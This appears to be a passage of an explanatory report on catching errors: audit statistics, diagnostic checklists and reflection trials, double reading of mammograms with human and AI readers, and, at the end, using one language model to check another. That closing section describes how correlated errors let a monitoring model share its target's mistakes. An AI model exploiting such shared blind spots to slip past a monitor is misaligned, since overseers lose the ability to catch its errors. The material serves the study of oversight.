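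An audit that finds no errors still gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is close to −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

| Checks with no error found | 3/*n* | Exact limit |
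|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

If 300 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1% or higher, an audit of 300 would find no errors at most about one time in twenty. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of checks, or 1.6% for 300 checks. Three errors raise it to 2.6%.

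Auditors can detect high error rates with far fewer checks. About a quarter of Mistral-7B's confident trivia answers were wrong, so an auditor who checked 11 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

An audit measures the error rate well but catches few of the errors, because the share of errors it finds is only about the share of answers it checks. In the invented example of 800 confident answers with 200 errors, an auditor who checks 80 at random will find about 20 errors and can estimate that a quarter of the confident answers are wrong, but the other 180 errors will remain. If a service gives 100,000 confident answers and 1% are wrong, 300 random checks will find about three of the 1,000 errors.

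To catch more errors with the same effort, a reviewer needs a signal that ranks the confident answers by how likely they are to be wrong, such as Wang's probe. But only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, so a reviewer might split their time between the top-ranked answers and the random sample. The audited answers can also be used as marked examples to train such a probe.

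The 3/*n* rule assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit doubles, so 300 clean checks put the error rate below 2% instead of 1%. An auditor who shares the model's misconceptions could pass every answer and learn nothing about the errors they have in common.

The limit also applies only to the mix of answers in the sample. If 15 of the 300 answers concern drug doses, an audit that finds no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to 18% on doses. An auditor who cares about doses needs to sample them separately. Any new version of the model needs a new audit.

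Missing cases can distort an error estimate even more. In the hospital units that requested an autopsy for nearly every death, between 50% and 92% of families gave permission, depending on the unit. An auditor might select 300 answers, find no errors in 240 and be unable to establish whether the other 60 are correct. The 240 checks put an upper limit of about 1.25% on the error rate only if the other 60 answers resemble them. At worst, all 60 are wrong and the error rate in the sample is 20%.

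Where an audit is feasible, it can show whose certainty deserves trust. Karwinski and Hartveit (1989), in *Death certification*, compared 742 autopsies from 1975 with 833 from 1984. Between those years, doctors became less interested in autopsies and more certain of their diagnoses, almost entirely because they were surer about circulatory disease. Their errors were frequent in both years, so the extra certainty was unjustified. Surgeons also lost interest in autopsies, but their diagnoses largely matched the autopsy findings.

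## Checklists and forced alternatives in diagnosis

A doctor who reviews a case a second time usually has no new information. A checklist can provide some while the doctor is still deciding. Some checklists only remind the doctor to consider other diagnoses, while others name specific ones.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) compared both approaches in a randomised experiment with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, they watched a 30-second video of an actor, chose from 30 tests and interpreted the results. They then gave a single diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

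One group of students had no aid. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered before choosing one, which is a forced alternative. A third group did the same but also had a differential diagnosis checklist, an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. The list contained the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients, and some students in this group had a second version that contained it for the other three instead. Kämmer and colleagues warned everyone in this group that the answer might not be on the list.

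| | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Had to list alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Checklist with the answer | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Checklist without the answer | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

Students who had to list alternatives were only 4 percentage points more accurate than those with no aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A checklist containing the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 points. With a checklist that lacked it, accuracy was 6 points lower than with no aid, but this difference was not statistically significant.

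The students' own lists help explain the benefit. Students who had to think of alternatives themselves listed the right diagnosis in 69% of cases. With the complete checklist, this rose to 89%, so the checklist led some students to diagnoses they would otherwise have missed. It also made the task easier, because students only had to recognise the diagnosis. Even with the right diagnosis on the checklist, students left it off their own lists in 11% of cases. In about another 14%, they listed it but chose something else.

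### More confidence from the same tests

The incomplete checklist raised average confidence from about 59 to 68 without improving accuracy. The complete checklist raised confidence to about 73. After adjusting for case difficulty and whether the final diagnosis was right, Kämmer and colleagues estimated that each kind of checklist added about 10 points of confidence, so the increase was not just a result of students being right more often.

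Confidence in wrong diagnoses seems to have risen about as much as confidence in right ones. With no aid, students were on average 10.6 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. This gap was 10.2 points with the incomplete checklist but only 3.2 points with the complete one, which would mean that confidence was then a poor guide to which diagnoses were still wrong. But the 3.2-point figure comes from just 17 students, and the differences between the gaps were not statistically significant.

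The students had no additional test results to justify their extra confidence. They ordered between 22 and 24 of the 30 available tests on average in every condition, and the tests they chose were about equally relevant. They were already ordering most of the tests, so a checklist could not have prompted many more. But the experiment does show that students can become surer of a diagnosis after reading a list of possibilities, without gathering more evidence.

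This matters if confidence determines which cases receive a second opinion. Suppose a hospital reviews every diagnosis with a confidence below 65. Average confidence would be below that threshold without an aid and above it with an incomplete checklist. The checklist could then raise confidence in a wrong diagnosis enough that no colleague reviews it.

### How complete does a checklist need to be?

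No checklist can include every possible diagnosis, so its value depends on how often it contains the right one. Call this probability *q*. Using the raw averages from the experiment, expected accuracy with a checklist is

0.75*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*) = 0.43 + 0.32*q*

This equals the 0.49 that students achieved with no aid when *q* is 0.06/0.32, or about 19%. By this calculation, a checklist improves accuracy if it contains the answer more than about one time in five. One that contains it nine times in ten would raise accuracy to about 0.72.

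The break-even point is very imprecise, mainly because the harm from an incomplete checklist is uncertain. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimated a gain of 23 points from the complete checklist and a loss of 3 from the incomplete one, which puts the break-even point at about 12%. The 95% interval for the incomplete checklist ran from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9. If the true loss were 15 points, the break-even point would be 39%. If an incomplete checklist did no harm, a checklist would be worth using whenever it had any chance of containing the answer.

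The break-even point also depends on what the checklist is compared with. A hospital could require doctors to list alternatives without giving them a checklist. Students who did this were 53% accurate, and compared with that, the checklist breaks even at about 31%.

A larger problem is that the calculation treats the missing diagnoses as if they were typical. Real checklists are most likely to omit rare conditions, which doctors are also likely to overlook. Suppose doctors would misdiagnose 20 of 100 patients, and a checklist omits the right diagnosis for 10 of those 20 but includes it for everyone else. The checklist is 90% complete, but it can correct at most half of the errors.

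Doctors might also rely more on a checklist that is nearly always complete. The students knew that theirs might lack the answer, and half the time it did. A doctor who has found the answer on the list in 50 straight cases may not look beyond it in the 51st. Finally, the calculation gives all errors the same weight and leaves out the extra minute or so per case and the rise in confidence.

### General checklists

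AHRQ, a US government agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes process-focused checklists from content-specific ones. Process-focused checklists apply to any patient and prompt the doctor to think more carefully, with questions such as "what else can it be?" Content-specific checklists supply knowledge about a particular complaint or test, or prompt the doctor to retrieve it.

Many general checklists are a form of cognitive forcing, which means making doctors stop and question their first impression. One, called SLOW, prompts doctors to ask whether they are sure and why, what data is lacking, what if the opposite is true, and what the worst case would be. AHRQ reports that a randomised trial of SLOW, with participants ranging from medical students to senior doctors, found no effect on accuracy. Most other studies of process-focused checklists also found no significant effect.

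Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, tested a similar checklist with 88 final-year medical students in Malaysia. Its prompts covered threats to life or limb, what else the problem could be, the evidence for the diagnosis, and influences such as tiredness. Two of the four teaching groups had a two-hour tutorial on the checklist and two weeks to practise using it. All the students then took a 30-minute test on how new findings should affect decisions in ten cases. They earned points for agreeing with a panel of emergency doctors.

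The median score was 18.65 out of 30 with the checklist and 18.15 without it, and the difference was not significant. The checklist group scored higher on the first five cases (9.15 to 8.18) but lower on the last five (9.58 to 9.81). Some students said they had spent too long on the early cases and had to rush the rest. Chew and colleagues suggest that the checklist helped at first but took too much time. This is plausible, but they would need to repeat the test with a longer time limit to confirm it.

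### Checklists for a particular complaint or test

Content-specific checklists have a better but mixed record. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of published trials, includes several positive results. Cardiology trainees averaged 0.39 errors with a checklist for reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), compared with 1.04 without it. Medical students detected 50% of abnormalities on chest X-rays with a checklist and 42% without. A checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only when they could gather more information while using it.

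Trials with real patients are rare. In *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019) searched for studies of audit and communication strategies, in which they included checklists. They found only 26 studies in which clinicians had used such a strategy with real patients, nine of them randomised.

A checklist may have made little difference to diagnostic errors in a randomised trial in Iowa. The trial involved 14 doctors and 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. After examining a patient, doctors in the checklist group read aloud a list of, on average, 22 possible causes of the main symptom. Their error rate was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for doctors working as usual, but with so few patients the difference could be due to chance.

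Reading the list increased the average number of diagnoses doctors considered from 4.3 to 6.5 and took 80 seconds. It led to only one correction among 53 patients, when a doctor realised that medication, not kidney failure, was making a patient's legs swell. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis. One correction lowers the error rate by about 2 percentage points, so reading the list can't directly explain most of the difference in error rates. Knowing that a checklist was coming may have made the doctors think harder beforehand, or the groups may have differed in other ways.

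Two other studies found no benefit. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave lists of possible diagnoses to 18 of 36 senior trainees in oral and facial surgery and had all 36 diagnose ten written cases. Those without the lists made slightly more errors, but the difference was not significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) had 31 paediatricians in Spain each read ten children's ECGs. About half used a checklist of ten warning signs and the heart conditions they might indicate. These doctors identified 72.5% of the ECGs that showed a risk of sudden death, while those without the checklist identified 79.2%, again not a significant difference. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough when doctors lack expertise. A reminder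 to look for an abnormal wave helps only if the doctor can recognise one.

A checklist may also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* reports that checklists for mental disorders could improve therapists' accuracy and help them avoid diagnosing disorders that patients didn't have. But therapists who used them missed more disorders that patients had, and were more confident in their decisions.

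### Reminders about bias compared with reminders about content

Comparing the two kinds of checklist on the same cases gives better evidence about which works. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) did this with 61 trainee doctors and 20 ECGs in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. The trainees wrote an interpretation of each ECG, then moved to a new screen to check it. One group was told only to check carefully. The second had a debiasing checklist, with questions such as whether any cognitive bias had affected their judgment. The third had a list of six features to check, including the heart's rate and rhythm.

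Half of the ECGs were designed to cause mistakes. Some came with patient notes that suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and others showed more than one important problem, so a trainee who stopped after finding the first would miss the rest. Trainees made an average of 1.08 errors on the ECGs with misleading notes and 1.82 on those with several problems, compared with 0.67 on the ordinary ones. Neither checklist significantly reduced errors, and the debiasing checklist didn't help even on the ECGs designed to cause mistakes.

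The trainees revised only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%), the same share that the McMaster residents changed when they chose which diagnoses to revise. The revised interpretations averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after. Sibbald and colleagues conclude that urging clinicians to think harder has little or no effect on errors if they can draw only on what they already know.

The feature list did no better, although it was content-specific. It only showed the trainees where to look, and they still had to work out what they were seeing. The complete checklist in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment included the diagnosis itself. Both count as "content-specific", but the complete checklist gives the user much more help.

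In a Japanese study, 188 medical students diagnosed five written cases quickly, then again after reading each of two kinds of checklist, a general one and one listing possible diagnoses for each complaint. The complaint-specific list raised the share of correct diagnoses by 5 or 6 percentage points and the general one by only 1 or 2, whichever came first. Students who read the general checklist first went from 60% correct to 62%, then to 67%, while those who read the complaint-specific list first went from 53% to 59%, then to 60%. AHRQ notes that the gain was on difficult cases and that accuracy on easy ones fell.

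There is some evidence that checklists can make doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. In a Dutch study, general practice residents read nine ECGs without help and read them again a week later with either a debiasing checklist or a feature list. Their accuracy and average confidence didn't change significantly, but on the second reading the more confident residents were more clearly the more accurate ones. The study had no group that reread the ECGs without a checklist, so practice could explain the improvement. Because it compared residents with each other, the study also doesn't show whether any of them became less sure of the particular ECGs they got wrong.

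### Guided reflection

Guided reflection, also called deliberate reflection, is a form of forced alternative that takes much more effort than answering a question such as "what else can it be?". The doctor writes down a first diagnosis and lists the findings for and against it, then does the same for other possible diagnoses before making a final choice. The procedure adds no outside information.

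*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* tested this with 186 students and four written cases. One group gave only a first impression. The other two completed the reflection procedure and were asked to name either two or six alternatives. Their final diagnoses were right in 42% and 41% of cases, compared with 47% for the first-impression group, but the difference was not significant. Reflection corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and made 40 correct ones wrong. The students' confidence hardly changed.

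When students reflected, the options they wrote down included the right diagnosis in 70% of cases with two alternatives and 72% with six, though students who had to name six managed only three on average. These figures don't show that reflection improved the students' ideas, because having several guesses makes it easier to include the right answer. But in nearly 30% of cases, a student had written down the right diagnosis, couldn't tell that it was right, and chose another.

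Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) had a more positive result in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*. They gave 61 final-year students in Brazil 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 skin conditions from a picture. Some students then spent three and a half minutes on guided reflection, while the others spent the same time looking for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

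| | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Guided reflection | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Word puzzle | 40.5% | 38.4% |

The final difference of 11 points overstates the benefit, because the reflection group was already about 5 points ahead before reflecting. Reflection raised accuracy by 3.8 points, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two students, while the other group's accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The difference between these changes was statistically significant. However, the researchers assigned whole clinical rotations to each condition instead of randomising individual students, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

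Reflection didn't significantly affect students' confidence or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. On the six hardest pictures, students who had reflected were right only 23% of the time but were 59% confident on average. They were about as overconfident on these pictures as students who had done the puzzle.

### Does prior knowledge explain the difference?

Costa Filho and colleagues argue that students need some knowledge of a condition to benefit from reflecting on it. On the six easiest pictures, the reflection group's final accuracy was 77%, compared with 60% for the other group. On the six hardest, it was 23% compared with 17%, and the difference was not significant. These results fit their explanation, but they judged the pictures' difficulty by the same students' performance, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the reflection group's initial lead.

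Prior knowledge doesn't easily explain why reflection helped in Brazil and not in the earlier study, because the students who reflected started from almost the same accuracy in both (46% in Brazil and 45% to 49% in the earlier study). The time they had for their first diagnosis may matter more, though neither study tested this. The Brazilian students had only 30 seconds, so they may have had knowledge they hadn't yet used. The earlier study allowed up to 15 minutes per case and didn't limit the time for the first impression, so those students may have done most of their useful thinking before they began the formal procedure.

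The evidence therefore suggests that a prompt helps under fairly narrow conditions. It must supply or bring to mind an answer that the person lacked, and the person must know enough to recognise that answer as right. Kämmer and colleagues' complete checklist met both conditions in many cases. General reminders usually fail the first because they supply no answer and rarely bring one to mind. Guided reflection can bring the right answer to mind, but students often failed to choose it.

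It is less clear whether even a complete checklist would correct confident errors, because none of these trials selected cases in which someone was already sure of a wrong diagnosis. The students in Kämmer and colleagues' trial had the checklist from the start, so they had no earlier diagnosis to defend. Both reflection studies recorded confidence in the first diagnosis, but neither reported separately how often students corrected the errors they were most sure of. A direct test would record each doctor's first diagnosis and confidence, show every doctor a list whether or not they wanted one, and count corrections only among the confident errors.

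## Second readers of mammograms

A second reader brings another person's judgment to the same evidence, which a checklist cannot do. Breast screening is a good place to see what this adds, because many programmes have two people read every image, however sure the first one is. The residents in Staal and colleagues' study wanted help almost as often when they were right as when they were wrong. These programmes avoid that problem because they don't ask first readers whether they want help.

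A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes offer one to women without symptoms every two or three years. Two trained readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If both decide not to, she waits for her next invitation. If they disagree, most programmes use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decides. In blinded double reading, the second reader can't see the first reader's decision.

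Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 consecutive screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists read them without knowing each other's decisions. There was no arbitration, so one reader's suspicion was enough to recall a woman.

| | First reader | Added by second reader | Total |
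|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| Recalled without cancer | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 4.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 |

The second reader therefore found about 12% of the cancers in the table. Finding each extra cancer took about 7.5 extra recalls, compared with 4.8 recalls for each cancer the first reader found.

Each extra cancer found also took about 1,200 extra readings, but readings are cheap. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a Dutch screening examination at €66 in 2014, and less than 10% of that went to the radiologists. If both readings cost the same, each cost less than €3.30, so the second readings cost less than about €4,000 per extra cancer. Further tests for the 530 women without cancer would add to that.

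Some of the 82 extra cancers may not have needed finding. Among the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some low-grade cancers would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to treatment without any benefit. Coolen and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the 82 were overdiagnosed. They also point out that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody would read after them, so a single reader might miss fewer cancers than these first readers did.

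### Cancers that both readers pass

When both readers miss a cancer, they agree, so nothing prompts another look. The cancer is then found only if it causes symptoms before the next screening, which makes it an interval cancer, or if a later mammogram shows it. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers over two years, or 1.6 per 1,000 examinations. Screening had found 704 cancers, including six found because the staff who took the images raised concerns. The programme's sensitivity, the share of known cancers that it found, was therefore 704 out of 866, or 81%.

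The first reader missed 250 of the 866 known cancers. The second reader found 82 of those 250, which gives a rough catch rate of one third.

That understates how well second readers do with visible cancers, because many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at 119 such mammograms from a Swiss programme and found visible signs of cancer in 31%. If the same share applied to the Dutch interval cancers, about 50 were visible, and the second reader caught 82 of roughly 138 visible cancers that the first had missed, or 59%. This estimate is rough because people looking back know that a cancer appeared later and may see signs that nobody would have noticed at the time.

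Screening programmes can make such estimates because most dangerous cancers are eventually detected. In many other tasks, nothing comparable later reveals the errors that reviewers missed. If two reviewers approve a summary with the same factual error, the error may never be discovered, and their agreement will look like evidence that the summary was right.

Studies of double reading rarely record how confident the readers were. Norway's programme comes closest, because each radiologist gives each breast a score from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed these scores for 487,118 women. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 697 (23%) had a score of 1 from one of the two radiologists. If first and second readers were equally likely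 to be the one who missed the cancer, a single reader would have missed about 350 of the 3,024 (11.5%), which is very close to the Dutch result.

A score of 1 means the radiologist didn't even see something "probably benign", so these errors left no recorded sign of doubt. But the score measures suspicion of cancer, which isn't quite the same as confidence. A radiologist who hesitates for a minute before choosing 1 leaves the same record as one who passes the image at a glance.

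The Norwegian scores also show how often two readers make the same mistake. Both radiologists had scored 735 of the 911 interval cancers (81%) as 1. This is false agreement, in which two checkers accept the same false claim. As in the Swiss images, many of these cancers were probably invisible at the time, so a third reader of the same mammograms would have missed them too.

### Settling disagreements

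Recalling every woman whose mammogram the readers disagree on finds the most cancers, but it also causes the most false alarms. Arbitration can remove many of these false alarms. In Danish data from *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the first reader had a sensitivity of 63.5%. Two readers with arbitration reached 74.0% while wrongly recalling about the same share of women without cancer as the first reader alone.

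Arbitrators also dismiss some correct suspicions. In Norway, the radiologists discuss every examination to which either of them gave a score of 2 or more, and consult a third if they can't agree. They discussed 7.4% of examinations because only one radiologist was suspicious, and dismissed the suspicion in three quarters of these. Of the 27,008 women whose examinations were dismissed, 340 had a cancer diagnosed before or at the next screening. Recalling all 27,008 would have more than doubled the programme's recalls, with about 79 extra recalls for each of those cancers. Further tests might still have missed some of the cancers, since some of the suspicious spots were probably unrelated to the cancer that appeared later.

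Still, the odds of an interval cancer were about 2.4 times as high for women whose suspicious examinations were dismissed as for women whom both radiologists had scored 1. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening the first group again after one year, which would make some use of the disagreement without recalling them all immediately.

### Seeing the first reader's decision

A second reader who can see the first reader's decision may be influenced by it, which makes the two readers' errors more alike. Suppose first readers miss 100 visible cancers, and blinded second readers would find 60 of them. If seeing "no recall" persuades the second readers to dismiss ten of those 60, they will report only 50. The other ten will never reach an arbitrator, because the two readers no longer disagree about them.

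The same thing can happen with false alarms. If the first reader wrongly recalls a woman and an independent second reader judges her mammogram normal, an arbitrator can correct the mistake. But if the second reader goes along with the recall, many programmes will recall her without arbitration.

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect among 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. The second reader was blinded for 34% of the women, depending mostly on the centre's usual practice, and arbitrators settled all disagreements. The probabilities below are for a woman's first screening, adjusted for her age and for differences between readers and centres.

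| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, blinded | Second reader recalls, not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers who could see the first reader's recall were about 5 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Seeing that the first reader had passed an image made no measurable difference. This may be because first readers pass about 95% of images, so a second reader learns very little from seeing one more pass.

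In these English centres, seeing the first decision seems to have led second readers to repeat false alarms more than missed cancers. Consistent with this, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinding and 4.16% without it, while sensitivity was almost the same, at 82.4% and 82.6%. But blinding doesn't explain all of the difference in recalls, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier decision to see. The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or different patients.

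An earlier Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, also points to shared misses. Sensitivity was 75.5% without blinding and 83.1% with it, and interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women. The Dutch programme had no arbitration, which may explain why its results differed from England's. A second reader who disagreed with a pass knew that the woman would be recalled on their word alone, and might have hesitated. Neither study tested this explanation.

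How much a second reader defers may depend on who made the first decision. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in north-east Scotland. The second reader was initially blinded to the first decision but could choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. For four of the ten readers with enough data, agreement with the same partners differed significantly depending on who read first, which is hard to explain if both were judging independently.

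The computer system didn't record when second readers looked at the first decision, so de Vries and colleagues could only infer its influence. They found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it detected. But they had no data on interval cancers, and a cancer that both readers missed would show up only in that data, so their results provide little reassurance about shared misses.

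### Cross-checking in emergency departments

Most doctors treat patients without a second person examining the same evidence. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) describes CHARMED, a trial of a quicker kind of check in six French emergency departments. Three times a day, senior doctors met in pairs. Each briefly presented all their current patients, including the main findings, the suspected diagnosis and the plan, and the other commented. As in screening, doctors had to present their patients whether or not they had doubts.

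The colleague isn't blinded, though, and knows only what the treating doctor mentions. The colleague can learn more by asking questions, as one of the protocol's sample conversations shows. A doctor describes a breathless woman with chronic lung disease and plans to admit her for inhaled treatment. The colleague asks about her clinical findings, learns that her temperature is 38.2 °C, and suggests antibiotics and a steroid.

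Each department spent one period with cross-checks and one without, in random order. Reviewers who didn't know which period a patient came from then searched the records for errors. According to *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018), 54 of 840 patients (6.4%) had an adverse event with cross-checking, compared with 90 of 840 (10.7%) without it, a difference of about one patient in every 24.

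The trial counted near misses, errors that could have caused harm but didn't, as adverse events. Near misses fell by 47% and account for most of the improvement. Preventable serious events fell by 29%, but the 95% interval ran from a 57% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial doesn't show that cross-checking prevented serious harm. It counted mistakes in both treatment and diagnosis, and the protocol included no measure of doctors' confidence. Some of the benefit may have come from doctors thinking more carefully because they knew they would soon have to explain each case to a colleague.

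### AI as one of the readers

Radiologists are in short supply, and several research groups have tested whether AI can do part of the reading. It might also detect cancers that two human readers would both miss. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system from Google flagged 25% of the mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the cancer's exact location in 58% of these, or about 15% of all interval cancers.

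An AI system's flag helps only if someone acts on it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two human readers with one human reader plus Google's system, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated the cases under each centre's usual rules. The table shows the share of later cancers that at least one reader had flagged, and the share still recalled after arbitration.

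| Cancers diagnosed later | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI system roughly doubled the share of interval cancers flagged by at least one reader, human or AI, but arbitration removed most of the gain. In all, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, including 80 of women whose cancers the original screening had missed.

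The arbitrators also overruled the AI system on 2,307 women who had no cancer, so about 96% of their decisions to overrule it were right, and it would be unfair to call them simply too dismissive. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the AI system had marked only the wrong places. The arbitrators saw boxes around suspicious areas without any score or explanation. They also often had earlier mammograms that the AI system hadn't analysed, which gave them some reason to dismiss an area that had looked the same three years before. Still, the people who settle a disagreement may repeat the original error, which is a serious difficulty for any check meant to catch errors that people share.

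Overall, the person and the AI system did about as well as two people. This pairing cut human readings by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. Assuming an arbitration takes as long as five readings, total reading time still fell by about 40%.

An AI system can also be added without replacing either human reader. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial system that flagged cases for further review after ordinary double reading. The extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the system, but the result suggests that two readers miss some cancers that people can recognise when a case is flagged for another look.

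In a German study of more than 460,000 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could use an AI system that made a prediction only when it was confident. Its "safety net" alerted them to examinations it rated as suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every five accepted.

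The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work, which implies that about one examination in eight had two human readers.

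Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, published in January 2026.

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

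Every extra cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helps the woman. Together with the interval cancers, the two sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. That is 76 more cancers found but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives if they would have become dangerous later, but some may be overdiagnosed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown that AI increases detection.

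MASAI also gives up the main principle of double reading, since it uses an AI score to choose which mammograms get a second human reader. If the AI system confidently gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist will read the mammogram. The interval cancer results suggest that this didn't do much harm overall, perhaps because the AI system acts as another reader for every mammogram.

None of these arrangements can find a cancer that doesn't show on a mammogram. That requires a different test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in which an AI system picked out women who seemed to be at high risk although their mammograms had been judged negative. Among these women, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high in those who then had an MRI scan as in those who didn't. The AI system had only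 the same kind of image that the readers had already passed, but its score was used to help decide who should get a test that could provide new evidence.

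## A second model as the checker

Two radiologists find more cancers than one because each catches some that the other misses. AI developers rely on the same idea when they use one language model to check another. Models already grade test answers, filter training text and monitor other models at work. Running a second model is cheap enough that it can check every answer, including those the first model gives with high confidence, and a person can review any case where the two disagree. But if both models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a review.

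Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this kind of false agreement happens. They asked 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, to judge the same claims separately. The claims came from five collections, including simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews.

### How often two checkers share an error

The first model accepts a share *p*₁ of the false claims, and the second accepts a share *p*₂. If their errors on these claims are independent, both models accept a share *p*₁*p*₂ of them.

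To allow for correlated errors, score each model 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models are wrong, so the average product is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the scores is this average minus the product of the separate averages, or FA − *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score that is always 0 or 1 is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

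FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

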